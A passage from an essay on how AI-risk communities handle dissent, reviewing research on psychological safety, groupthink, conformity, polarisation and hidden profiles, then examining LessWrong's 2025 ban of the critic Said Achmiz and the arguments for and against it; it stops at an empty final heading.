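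Some standards may even make people feel safer. In a study by Ashauer and Macan, leaders assigned teams "mastery" goals, which focus on learning to do a difficult task well rather than on how others will judge the result. These goals had a fairly large positive effect on psychological safety (0.78 standard deviations), and Capezio and colleagues gave the study their second-highest grade. A seminar leader could try setting a mastery goal by asking speakers to find the weakest step in their own argument.

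Psychological safety can protect bad conduct as well as honest error. Frazier and colleagues cite a study by Pearsall and Ellis in which teams with strongly utilitarian members, who judge acts by their consequences, were more likely to cheat when they felt safe with one another. Utilitarian ideas are influential in effective altruism, so the result is worth testing there.

### Safety among strangers

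Edmondson studied teams with a fixed membership and shared responsibility for a product. She argued that beliefs about how colleagues will react form gradually, and that the consequences have to matter to people, as they do in a continuing working relationship. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes her as calling psychological safety "very much a local phenomenon", typical of groups of four to twenty people. This describes a research team at an institute or AI company well, but not a forum with thousands of members. Capezio and colleagues excluded studies of virtual and dispersed teams, so their review can't show whether her findings extend to forums.

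A forum may not have a single level of psychological safety. Researchers could test this by giving Edmondson's questionnaire to a random sample of members and checking whether their answers agree. If regulars feel safe and newcomers don't, the average describes neither group. Small circles of regulars who have argued with each other for years might resemble the teams Edmondson studied more than the whole forum does.

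Authors and critics also have conflicting interests. One statement in Edmondson's questionnaire is "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues", and another is that no teammate would deliberately undermine the respondent's work. At the furniture company, people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other (a correlation of 0.34). Team members share a product, so someone who finds a flaw in a colleague's design helps them both. On a forum, a critic may gain standing by demolishing a stranger's post, and the stranger may reasonably feel that the critic is undermining her. The correlation could well be zero or even negative there.

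Rules that make authors feel safer can make critics feel less safe. If a forum expects critics to be gentle and suggest a fix, newcomers may be more willing to post half-formed ideas, but a reader who has found a fatal flaw and has no fix may say nothing. Fewer people may post at all, though, if critics can write whatever they like. Experiments on rude feedback can help measure the benefits and harms of bluntness.

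Much of the conflict goes away if safety means protection from punishment and not from disagreement. Edmondson's definition supports this reading, since she describes confidence that the team won't "embarrass, reject, or punish someone for speaking up". An author can then expect readers not to mock her or bring up an old mistake in every later thread, but they may still point out a flaw in her argument. The critic is entitled to the same treatment when his objection turns out to be wrong.

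Embarrassment is harder to rule out, because being wrong in front of thousands of readers is embarrassing however kindly they point out the mistake. Some of those readers also evaluate grants. A funder who sees an applicant make a basic error has learned something about the applicant's competence, and it would be odd to ignore it, so safety and standards conflict here. Funders can reduce the conflict by giving applicants credit for correcting their mistakes quickly, but an applicant who knows that funders read the forum still has a reason to post only what she is sure of.

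## Is groupthink a sound diagnosis?

Fear and futility explain why one person keeps quiet. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, published his theory of groupthink in 1971 to explain how a whole group of able people could talk itself into a terrible decision. His meaning was much more specific than today's, which covers almost any agreement people dislike. Most of his theory has done badly in tests.

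### Janis's model

Janis defined groupthink as the way people think in a close-knit group when their wish for unanimity overrides their motivation to weigh alternatives realistically. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lays out his model as a causal chain. Certain conditions lead members to seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms and then seven defects in decision-making, and these defects make a good outcome unlikely.

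Janis thought cohesion was the main condition for groupthink, necessary but not sufficient. The other conditions are structural faults and stress. A group has structural faults if it is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite answer, it has no habit of working methodically, or its members share a background and an ideology. Stress can come from an outside threat, when members have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or from a loss of confidence caused by recent failures, a very hard task, or a choice in which every option seems immoral.

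Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, lists the eight symptoms under Janis's three headings:

| Type | Symptoms |
|---|---|
| Overestimating the group | An illusion of invulnerability; an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality |
| Closed-mindedness | Explaining away warnings; stereotyping outsiders |
| Pressure towards uniformity | Self-censorship; an illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards", who take it on themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information |

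A group with symptoms of groupthink considers too few options and objectives. It doesn't examine the risks of its preferred plan or reconsider options it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, reads the results selectively, and makes no contingency plan.

Janis's best-known example is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy and his advisers had approved the plan. In Janis's account, they underrated Castro's army and assumed that the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed, although some 80 miles of swamp and jungle lay in the way. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, opposed the invasion in memos but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert privately told him to stop pressing the point, which in Janis's terms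 made Robert Kennedy a mindguard. Many of the same men handled the Cuban missile crisis well 18 months later. Janis used that crisis and the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, as contrasting examples of good decisions.

Janis wrote in 1989, as quoted by Aldag and Fuller, that to diagnose groupthink an analyst must find "practically all the symptoms", the conditions that lead to them, and the defects that should follow.

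### The historical cases

In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, Esser (1998) judged a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues the most rigorous of the historical studies. For each of ten decisions, Tetlock's team sorted a fixed set of statements about group dynamics by how well they fitted the published accounts. They compared the results with ideal profiles of groupthink and careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's classifications of all seven of his cases. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also matched the groupthink profile. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not, so the method doesn't classify every fiasco as groupthink.

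Tetlock's team found much less support for Janis's account of the causes. Structural faults strongly predicted agreement-seeking, but cohesion and stress hardly did. An earlier reanalysis by Clark McCauley suggests why. Cohesion and outside threat were high in all the cases he examined, including the two good decisions, so they couldn't explain why the others went wrong.

All this evidence comes from accounts by people who already knew the outcome. Aldag and Fuller cite research showing that people who learn of a bad outcome infer that the process was bad too. They also criticise a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which Esser and a colleague found that the official report contained twice as many statements suggesting groupthink as statements against it. The study had no comparison group, and Esser and his colleague conceded that any theory of poor decision-making might have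 fitted the many defects they found.

McCauley also asked whether members believed what they agreed to. He found signs of compliance, or publicly going along with a view one privately rejects, in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions. In the other four groupthink cases, members seemed to have accepted the group's view. This difference matters a great deal for claims of suppressed dissent, because a group of sincere believers can be disastrously wrong without anyone withholding an objection. Promising those members that they may speak freely will not bring out doubts they don't have.

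Even the Bay of Pigs may be a poor example of groupthink. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the case using documents the government had declassified since Janis wrote. According to Rose's summary, he found evidence of political considerations but not necessarily of groupthink. Kennedy had inherited the plan from Eisenhower after campaigning as a tough opponent of Castro, and cancelling it would have made him look weak. Similarly, an institute that says nothing about a disappointing result just before its grant comes up for renewal may appear to show groupthink when it is protecting its income.

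### The laboratory tests

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, tried to induce groupthink. They gave 60 groups of three students a problem about an assembly line on which one ageing worker kept falling behind. Raters scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers, when the case materials said none were available, earned a 1, and rotating the workers every hour earned a 7.

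To make half the groups cohesive, the experimenters gave them group names and had them spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, the experimenters told some groups that a camera was filming them and that recordings of badly functioning groups would be shown in training classes. The average scores were:

| | Low threat | High threat |
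|---|---|---|
| **Low cohesion** | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| **High cohesion** | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis would have predicted. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, and groups under threat without cohesion produced the best solutions. The symptoms didn't fit the theory either: members of cohesive groups reported less self-censorship than members of other groups, and threatened groups were, if anything, slightly less annoyed by dissent. Turner and colleagues point out that a group suffering from groupthink might not notice or admit its symptoms. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to test with questionnaires.

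In a follow-up, the experimenters played music to some of the threatened, cohesive groups and told them it would probably harm their performance, though it had made no difference in a pretest. These groups found better solutions than equally threatened groups without that excuse. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is an attempt to protect the group's good image. If they are right, a community is most at risk of groupthink, and least able to think clearly about criticism, when critics attack its reputation, for instance after a scandal.

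Of Janis's conditions, directive leadership has the most consistent support. In an experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders pressed for their own solution proposed fewer alternatives and used fewer of the available facts, and several later experiments had similar results. Aldag and Fuller object that this is almost true by definition, because a leader who discourages discussion of alternatives will get less of it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, add that experiments on leadership style had not found that directive leaders made the final decisions worse. There is also some evidence that sloppy procedures do harm.

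The evidence that cohesion causes groupthink is much weaker. In an experiment by Carrie Leana, groups of strangers censored themselves more than groups of students who had worked together for 15 weeks. Esser reports a meta-analysis of nine experiments that found no overall link between cohesion and decision quality. It did find a hint that cohesion harmed decisions in large groups held together by mutual liking rather than commitment to the task. That possibility is worth testing in AI risk communities, where colleagues are often also friends.

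Won-Woo Park made the most ambitious attempt to test the whole theory of groupthink, measuring all 24 of its variables in 64 teams of four students. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that only two of the 23 predicted relationships were supported, while seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Park's earlier review had also found that most studies only partly supported the theory.

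Nobody can be sure how much these failures count against the theory. Students who meet for an hour with nothing at stake differ from a president's inner circle during a crisis, so Janis could be right about the inner circle. But this defense also rules out applying the theory to a web forum, which is even less like Kennedy's cabinet room. Turner and Pratkanis also consider a looser reading, in which the effects depend on each group's particular combination of conditions. This reading fits the evidence better but predicts very little.

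Robert Baron defended the theory differently in 2005, arguing that self-censorship, false impressions of agreement and contempt for outsiders are real but occur in a far wider range of groups than Janis had in mind, including groups with no crisis and no particularly close ties. If he is right, these symptoms are poor evidence that a group is in unusual trouble. Suppose that 80% of groups that decide badly show self-censorship, and so do 70% of groups that decide well. If a group is initially equally likely to be either kind, finding self-censorship raises the chance that it decides badly from 50% to only 53% (0.8 ÷ 1.5).

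### Conformity

Several simpler ideas about groups have much better evidence. The oldest comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch put one real participant in a room with six to eight people who secretly worked for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, and on some rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants gave that answer too in 36.8% of those rounds.

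Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 202 usable participants and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. They then asked yes-or-no questions about politics. When the helpers all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the helpers all said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across five such questions.

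Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38%, which could mislead because the figure compares people pressured to say yes with people pressured to say no, and nobody answered without pressure. If both pressures were equally strong, each shifted about 19% of the answers. The questions were mild, and many participants had probably never thought about them, so people with settled views on AI may be harder to move.

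Intelligence and self-esteem had no reliable connection with conformity in this study, so a community of intelligent people may not be immune. The participants were among strangers, and people may conform more when the majority belongs to their own group. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which they did. Asch also found that a single ally who gave the right answer cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level, so one visible objection on a forum might make it much easier for others to object.

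Participants in these experiments had to answer aloud and immediately, whereas forum members can take a week to think, write under a pseudonym or say nothing. Conformity on a forum will therefore lead people to withhold their views more often than to make false statements.

### Group polarisation

When people who already lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to end up leaning further that way. Psychologists call this group polarisation. A 1986 meta-analysis by Daniel Isenberg found evidence for two causes. People hear new arguments, most of which favour the group's existing leaning, and they adjust their views to compare well with the other members. The arguments had the larger effect.

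Four researchers might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, 30%, 30% and 40%. Each has a different reason for worry, and all four know the same reason for calm. In a friendly and completely frank discussion, each hears three new reasons for worry and no new reason for calm, so their average estimate may well rise from 30% to 40% or more. Four sceptics who start at around 5%, each with a different reason for calm, could lower their estimates to 2% in the same way.

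Nobody in either group has suppressed anything, and everyone has responded sensibly to what they heard, but all the new arguments came from one side. Glen Whyte argued in 1989 that polarisation, together with the way a choice is framed and pressure for uniformity, could explain many of the fiascos that people blame on groupthink.

### Hidden profiles

Groups can also go wrong because each member knows something the others don't. Garold Stasser and William Titus began studying this in the 1980s with problems now called hidden profiles, in which the best option looks worse to each member alone and looks best only when they combine what they know.

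Suppose three reviewers have to fund one of two research plans, and every merit counts equally. Each reviewer knows two merits of plan A, which the others don't know. All three know the same three merits of plan B.

| | Merits of A | Merits of B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 knows | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Reviewer 2 knows | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Reviewer 3 knows | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Together they know | 6 merits | 3 merits |

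Each reviewer knows three reasons to prefer B and two to prefer A. If they simply vote, B wins unanimously, even though together they know six reasons to prefer A and only three to prefer B.

A discussion may not help much. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular merit she knows. Three reviewers know each merit of B, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Only one reviewer knows each merit of A, so the chance that it is mentioned is 30%. The reviewers will therefore spend much of the meeting on things they all already knew.

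To prefer A, a reviewer has to hear at least two of the four merits of A that are new to her. The chance of this is about 35%. There is a 41% chance that she hears exactly one and becomes undecided, and a 24% chance that she hears none and still prefers B. She will also have heard her colleagues praise B for the reasons she already had, which feels like confirmation but adds no information.

Real groups have the same difficulty. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, pooled 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had. They were about eight times less likely to find the best option when the information pointing to it was split among members than when every member had all the facts. Meeting in person or communicating by computer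 made no difference to the quality of the decision, so moving a discussion onto a forum does not in itself solve the problem.

A forum has some advantages over the groups in these studies. Its members can write long posts setting out everything they know, and they don't have to agree on a decision within the hour. But a reader who knows one odd fact about a training method may not realise that it matters to anyone else. Reassuring her wouldn't help, because she isn't afraid to speak and doesn't think it would be futile, but asking her what she knows might.

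### The charge against AI risk communities

Some insiders raise the charge of groupthink themselves, including the LessWrong moderators who worried about their own practice of rejecting criticism. Carla Zoe Cremer's 2020 post *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* argues more fully that a community that selects people for shared values and defers to its leading figures may get worse at noticing its own mistakes.

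Some of Janis's conditions for groupthink plausibly hold here. Many members share an ideology and a sense of outside threat, and some have little hope of a good solution. But groups can still make good decisions under such conditions. Esser describes a study of the jury that acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean of drug trafficking. The researchers found most of Janis's conditions but none of the symptoms of groupthink, and they attributed the absence of symptoms mainly to the jury's methodical procedures.

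To show groupthink in Janis's sense, a critic would first have to name a group that made a decision. "The AI safety community" is not such a group, since it has thousands of members and no leader or meeting. A grant panel, an institute's board or the executives who decide whether to release a model could qualify. Showing that the group's members agreed would not be enough, because people also agree when the evidence is good. The critic would need records or interviews showing nearly all the symptoms of groupthink and the decision-making defects that follow from them, and would ideally compare the group with a similar one that decided well.

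There isn't much of an illusion of unanimity on the field's largest question. Yudkowsky co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while in 2023 Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. People who differ this much in public could still share an unexamined assumption, such as what a very capable AI would be like. That would be a reasonable worry, but a critic would do better to identify the assumption than to call the problem groupthink.

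The narrower mechanisms are easier to test than groupthink is:

| Suspected problem | A way to check |
|---|---|
| Conformity | Ask the same people for their views anonymously and under their own names, and compare the answers |
| A directive leader | Compare discussions in which the most prominent person speaks first with ones in which she speaks last |
| Polarisation | Record each person's estimate before and after a discussion, in groups that lean each way |
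| A hidden profile | Ask reviewers separately for every relevant fact they know, then see how many of those facts came up when they met |

Different results would also call for different remedies, such as secret ballots for conformity or a round of written evidence for hidden profiles.

Critics of AI risk research are open to the same charge. A university department in which everyone thinks that talk of extinction is science fiction may have members with similar backgrounds, little contact with the other side and a low opinion of it. A company whose staff all believe in its safety plan may have all of these and a directive leader. Anyone who dislikes a consensus can call it groupthink. Aldag notes that people have blamed groupthink for Brexit, cancel culture and the scientific consensus on climate change, and that Dominic Cummings, formerly the British prime minister's chief adviser, used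 the word 15 times in his evidence to parliament about the pandemic. A critic who dismisses AI risk researchers as a cult shows one of the symptoms on Janis's list, stereotyping outsiders, but one symptom is no better evidence of groupthink among the critics than among the researchers.

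## Does blunt, demanding criticism improve ideas or drive people away?

A group that wants to catch its shared mistakes needs members who say unwelcome things. In 2025 LessWrong banned Said Achmiz, one of its most persistent critics, for three years. The argument that followed is an unusually full record of what members think harsh criticism does to a forum.

Achmiz had commented on LessWrong since 2010 and had 17,000 karma, a score based on other users' votes. He also ran GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. According to the moderators, other users complained about him more than about anyone else. He asked authors to define terms or give examples, and if an answer didn't satisfy him, he said so and asked again.

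Both sides tend to conflate the critic's bluntness with his demands. "Examples?" is curt and demanding, but the same request written as three friendly sentences would be just as hard to answer. An insult with no argument is harsh without adding any rigour. Much of the dispute is about whether the bluntness or the demands did the damage, if either did.

### The case for the ban

Oliver Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. Moderators first warned him about eight years before the ban. In 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka lists four threads about his conduct that together run to some 192,000 words, about the length of two novels. (Achmiz replied that the moderators had started these threads and kept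 them going.)

Habryka described two conditions that online communities slide into and then struggle to leave. In the "sneer attractor", people tear things down without saying exactly what is wrong, so each reader can supply their own complaint and everyone seems to agree. In the "LinkedIn attractor", people protect one another's reputations and only praise is safe. Many members saw Achmiz as the person who kept LessWrong out of the LinkedIn attractor. Habryka thought they had a point, but he feared sneering more because he expected a sneering forum to die quietly as fewer people offered new ideas.

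In his account, threads with Achmiz followed a pattern. Achmiz asks a question or makes a brief criticism that implies the author has been careless. The author writes a long answer, and Achmiz calls it insufficient or confused. The author clarifies, and Achmiz responds the same way. If she asks by what standard he is judging her, he says he is only discussing the subject, not judging anybody. She gives up, feels that a lot of people on LessWrong hate her, and probably doesn't post again.

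Authors could ignore Achmiz, but Habryka argued that few felt able to. In 2020 Achmiz had written that authors always have an obligation to answer simple requests for definitions and examples, and that an author who doesn't "should be interpreted as ignorant". The moderators replied that authors have no such general obligation, but their reply was deep in a comment thread that most authors never saw.

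Habryka also borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. A punishment deters an offender only if it exceeds the gain divided by the probability of being caught. With a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of being caught, the punishment has to exceed 10. Veiled aggression is hard to prove, so by this reasoning it calls for a harsher penalty than open aggression.

A commenter objected that the formula leaves out people who are wrongly punished, and Habryka agreed that they matter. They could easily outnumber the people who are rightly punished. Suppose 100 people ask blunt questions and 10 of them mean to sneer. If moderators recognise half of those 10 and misread one in ten of the other 90, they will punish 5 people who were sneering and 9 who only wanted an answer.

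### The five-to-one guess

Habryka's "best guess" is that answering a critical comment properly takes about five times as long as writing it. If ten readers each spend ten minutes on a criticism, the author will need 500 minutes, or more than eight hours, to answer them all. For someone who writes posts in the evenings, that is most of a week's writing time. Habryka compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody floods a website with requests until it stops working. A few hostile readers could overwhelm any author this way, however good the post.

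Nobody has measured how much longer it takes to answer a criticism than to make one, and the ratio must vary a great deal. "Examples?" takes a few seconds to type. An author who has a good example ready can answer in two minutes, and admitting to having none takes a few seconds. In the replies to Raymond Arnold's *Moderation notes re recent Said/Duncan threads* (2023), the essayist Gwern called asking for examples one of the skills the forum most lacked. He thought that authors who complained about being asked should say when an idea was still speculative.

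The total is also 500 minutes only if all ten criticisms are different. If four of them make the same point, the author has seven answers to write, which takes 350 minutes. Other people read those answers too, and if 500 readers are each spared a minute of confusion, together they save as much time as the author would spend answering all ten criticisms.

A forum can't decide how much criticism is too much from the ratio of authors' time to critics' time alone, because the answer also depends on what that time achieves. Suppose each criticism takes 10 minutes of the critic's time and 50 of the author's, and one in 20 exposes a real error. Finding that error then takes 20 × (10 + 50) minutes, or 20 hours. That is well worth it for a post that will steer a million-dollar grant, but hard to justify for a speculative note that forty people will read.

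The time authors spend answering criticism has very little to do with its tone. A polite request for a definition takes as long to answer as a curt one, or longer, since most people feel they owe more to a polite critic. If authors leave because of the time it takes to respond, a rule about tone won't bring them back.

Some of Achmiz's opponents accepted this. Duncan Sabien, a writer who had clashed with him for years, wrote in the 2023 thread that asking for examples is good. He objected to people who make such requests in 85% or more of their comments and seldom do comparable work themselves. Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, found Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post worthwhile and most of his comments reasonable, but saw problems when a thread dragged on. That suggests limiting the number of comments, which the moderators tried in 2023. One member objected that a cap of three comments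 would also rule out the best conversations, which in their experience run to about thirty.

### The case against it

Zack Davis (2026), a friend of Achmiz, replied to Habryka in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. Davis has written more than a hundred LessWrong posts. One of them confused readers despite months of work, so Davis emailed Achmiz about how to revise it. Achmiz criticised one rewrite after another and kept objecting to a clever analogy that Davis liked, until Davis cut it. This made the passage duller but clearer. Davis thinks most people would have stopped objecting sooner to be kind.

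Habryka had opened by saying that some members think LessWrong forces you to get your arguments together, while others complain that you put a lot of effort into a post and commenters then tear apart some minor point in it. Davis thinks that nobody can have the first without the second, because a forum can force people to improve their arguments only if commenters point out what is wrong with them, including things the author would prefer not to discuss. Davis adds that the members who complain don't claim that the commenters are mistaken.

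That last inference is weaker than it looks because Habryka was paraphrasing an impression, not reporting a survey. At least one opponent of Achmiz did tell Davis that Achmiz's comments were often illogical. But Davis has a good point about how Habryka used his examples.

One of these examples is a 2018 essay in which Benjamin Hoffman tried to explain yeast well enough that readers could use it. Achmiz quoted two passages that seemed to clash and added only "Hm." He later disputed Hoffman's claim that a reader could now make hard cider from apples, and linked to instructions according to which naive methods produce poor results. Habryka presents Achmiz here as a critic who dismisses whatever an author says. Davis points out that Habryka never asks whether Achmiz was right about the cider. If he was, Hoffman's answer really was insufficient. Habryka also wrote that Achmiz had refused to do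 much of the thinking in that thread, but Davis found that at the time Habryka had called a 750-word comment by Achmiz there "a great comment".

Habryka could reply that a pattern of comments can do harm even if nearly every comment in it is sound. That may be true, and if so, checking the comments one by one won't refute him, but nobody can know what the forum gave up without checking them. Moderators who remove a critic without weighing whether he was right are removing disagreement for reasons other than its merits, which is how suppressed dissent differs from ordinary filtering. The ban shows how LessWrong treats a style of criticism, but the yeast thread had nothing to do with AI, so the ban is poor evidence that the forum silences either side of the argument about AI risk.

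Davis also thinks that Habryka misstated Achmiz's views on the duty to reply. On the same day in 2020, Achmiz had added that someone else could answer instead, or the author could answer in later work. In 2023 he told anyone who found a comment of his useless to "downvote and ignore" it. Most authors will not have read these clarifications either. Authors could already block him from their own posts, and eight had done so. Davis considers blocking a sufficient remedy.

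Davis responds to Habryka's claim about effort by arguing that checking a piece of work is usually easier than producing it, so any honest questioner will create more work for the author than he does himself. In Davis's view, an author who wants the truth should welcome the checking, and readers can vote down silly questions. This argument depends on readers being able to tell good questions from bad ones at a glance, which they often can't do on technical subjects. The author must then spend an hour answering a confident bad question or lose some of her reputation.

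The two sides also disagree about how a critic may express a low opinion of somebody. Habryka wrote that he could probably handle open disdain, because one can argue with it, but that he objected to disdain that a critic implies and then denies. Yet when Davis wrote in a moderation thread that the moderators were pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that such language could lead to a ban elsewhere on the site. Davis concludes that neither open nor veiled contempt is allowed, and that the real offence is to think badly of the wrong people. A simpler explanation is that Habryka wants critics to state their judgements plainly and without scorn. Plenty of people manage this, but the range of acceptable criticism is narrow and its limits are hard to judge.

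Habryka claims the authority to police the "vibe" of a comment even when he can't explain what is wrong with the wording, which makes it harder to tell what is allowed. He also says that Achmiz's work on related websites earned him extra tolerance. A newcomer who wrote the same way but hadn't done such work would presumably have been removed much sooner, and newcomers have less idea where the limits are.

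### What does the critic get out of it?

Wei Dai, a veteran member with 41,000 karma, raised a different problem in the comments under the ban, arguing that criticism is thankless. If a critic finds a fatal flaw in an average post, people soon forget both the post and the rebuttal, but if the critic is wrong, the post stays popular with the embarrassing comment still attached. Asking a quick question is less risky than writing a full rebuttal because it commits the critic to less. A forum that discourages quick questions will therefore get less criticism rather than better criticism.

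Some invented numbers show how this could work. A reader is 70% sure that she has found a flaw:

| | If she is right | If she is wrong | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rebuttal | +1 | −3 | −0.2 |
| Quick question | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

She asks the question. Now suppose moderators make curt questions disreputable, so that she loses 0.3 in standing each time she asks one. The question is now worth −0.1 to her, so she says nothing. She doesn't write the full rebuttal instead, because its expected value was already negative. For her to write one, the forum would have to raise the reward for being right from 1 to about 1.3, or cut the penalty for being wrong from 3 to about 2.3.

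Habryka's reply implies that LessWrong can reward good criticism, which he wants it to do. He points to its annual review of old posts and a front-page section that displays popular comments. He is far more willing to criticise people himself when he doesn't expect a war of attrition, and said other frequent critics had told him the same. Another commenter listed critical comments that had been well rewarded, including two with at least 70 karma and one that earned a bounty of about $700, and expected to keep criticising as before. Most of those comments were long and took a lot of work. They show that a skilled critic can be rewarded for full rebuttals, but they don't show how the forum treats a reader who has a small doubt and only five minutes to spare.

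Wei Dai also valued low-effort criticism as information. Other readers can infer from a lazy objection that at least one person looked at the post and came up with no better objection, which they couldn't infer if the post had no comments.

People disagree about whether critics will put more work into their criticism or stop criticizing when low-effort criticism becomes riskier. One way to test this would be to take random samples of posts from the year before the ban and the year after, and count how many received at least one substantive objection. Other things changed in that time, so the count wouldn't be conclusive, but it would be better evidence than predictions. The only evidence found so far is anecdotal. In 2025, one member predicted that the forum would lose about 5% of its value to them without Achmiz. In 2026, they wrote that it had become less useful over the past year, but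 they weren't sure how much the ban had to do with it.

### Who was deterred, and who felt represented?

Habryka wrote that many top authors cited Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment on LessWrong. Earlier in 2025, he had named Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and himself, along with "dozens of others". Davis checked two of these names. Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him, though he later added that he basically trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation the two of them had around 2019. Falkovich had written in 2018 that he used to view Achmiz negatively but came to view him positively after learning that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose.

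Others criticised Achmiz more plainly. Sabien had kept at least one essay off LessWrong because of him. Van Nostrand thought it would be good if Achmiz left. The user DirectedEvolution named him as one of three people who made the site worse for them, but didn't favour banning people from the whole site for that. Lukas Gloor called Achmiz's way of asking questions one of the most off-putting things about LessWrong, but a year later Gloor said he had since liked a couple of Achmiz's comments and couldn't recall a bad one. In 2023 Arnold could remember complaints about Achmiz from seven established users outside the moderation team. One of them had left over it, and three or four others took part less.

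A less prominent reader wrote after the ban that they had once drifted away from LessWrong, mainly because there was so much to learn, and attributed about one eighth of the decision to Achmiz. When blunt criticism drives people away, it is probably one of several reasons in most cases, which is why both sides can disagree about what caused the same departures.

Some users also felt that Achmiz spoke for them. One commenter wrote that he had represented a larger, quieter group who disliked certain popular posts, and that his ban would make it harder to disagree with nonsense because anyone who tried too hard might be made the next example. Another regular said they were closing their account in protest. Sting (2025), in *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?*, lists several authors with more than 5,000 karma who regretted the ban, including Alicorn, who has 30,000. Some people had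 mixed views of him. One author often found him "incredibly annoying" but thought he occasionally pointed out that the emperor had no clothes, which was valuable and which few others seemed able to do. The commenter sunwillrise, in *sunwillrise's Shortform*, thought that each of his comments might be worthwhile on its own, but that together they helped push something valuable away from the site.

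Sting wrote that it would be a strong argument for the ban if someone compiled direct quotes from authors other than Sabien who had left because of Achmiz, and their combined karma exceeded Achmiz's 17,000. Habryka removed Sting's post from the forum's listings and turned it into a comment under his announcement, to avoid many separate posts reopening the case. Davis searched the records and reported that the moderators had not done this to any other established user's personal post over the author's objections. The move made Sting's post harder to find, but LessWrong still allowed criticism of the ban. Davis's own attack on it appeared there as an ordinary post and got more votes for it than against.

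None of this testimony comes from a fair sample, because people who left for good were not there to comment. In 2023, Sabien proposed a sensible remedy, which was to ask roughly ten valued authors who had left whether stricter moderation would have changed their minds. He promised to take the result seriously if, say, five out of eight disagreed with him.

### "Killing Socrates"

In his 2023 essay *Killing Socrates*, Sabien had already made the general argument against critics who never build anything. He suggests that the Athenians who condemned Socrates may have had a case. Socrates asked others to define their terms and never had to defend a position himself, so he could win every exchange and gain status without making anything. Sabien thinks a city needs one or two people like that to say obvious truths that nobody else will. But young Athenians were copying Socrates, and Sabien argues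 that once enough people devote themselves to poking holes, those who build things stop or go where their work is more appreciated.

This argument depends on how many such critics there are, but Sabien gives no numbers, putting the dangerous share only at "a pretty small threshold". LessWrong had only one critic like Achmiz, whom Habryka himself described as uniquely bad. The argument would be stronger if others were imitating him. One member, who also found such critics annoying, objected that the forum can't choose a version of the same person who builds more and criticizes less, because that version isn't available. Achmiz could not reply under the essay because Sabien had blocked him. Arnold, who sympathized with both men, thought it "sketchy" to build feeling against someone in a place where he couldn't respond.

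An anonymous member of the Effective Altruism Forum, who had been there for more than seven years, reposted the essay and said they had more or less stopped posting on either site for the same reasons. Several people replied that they recognised the problem. One found comment sections more nitpicky than posts and wanted authors to be able to switch comments off. Another felt anxious about posting at all, but thought the forum had firmer norms against needless rudeness than most, and almost a custom of thanking authors before disagreeing with them.

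That comparison is useful, though it rests on a handful of comments. If people dread nitpicking even on a forum where critics say thank you first, rudeness can't be the whole explanation.

A commenter under Davis's post explained that "nitpicking" covers two kinds of criticism. In the first, someone points out that a sum in a proof should start from 1 instead of 0, which is a useful correction even though the proof survives. In the second, someone hears "I need to fill my car with gas" and replies that the speaker surely means the tank. The speaker made no mistake, and the critic has declined to understand an ordinary sentence. Authors ought to welcome the first kind and may reasonably resent the second. Davis replied that authors will sometimes dismiss the first kind as the second to spare themselves. Critics can just as easily present the second kind as the first.

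A few commenters asked whether great intellectual communities have actually been harsh. Some cited the early Royal Society in London, arguing that its members designed their etiquette so that gentlemen could check one another's experiments without risking a duel. Davis had always attributed the Society's success to the experimental method. The example suggests that strict checking and careful manners can go together, though one seventeenth-century institution can't settle the question.

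### Rudeness without content

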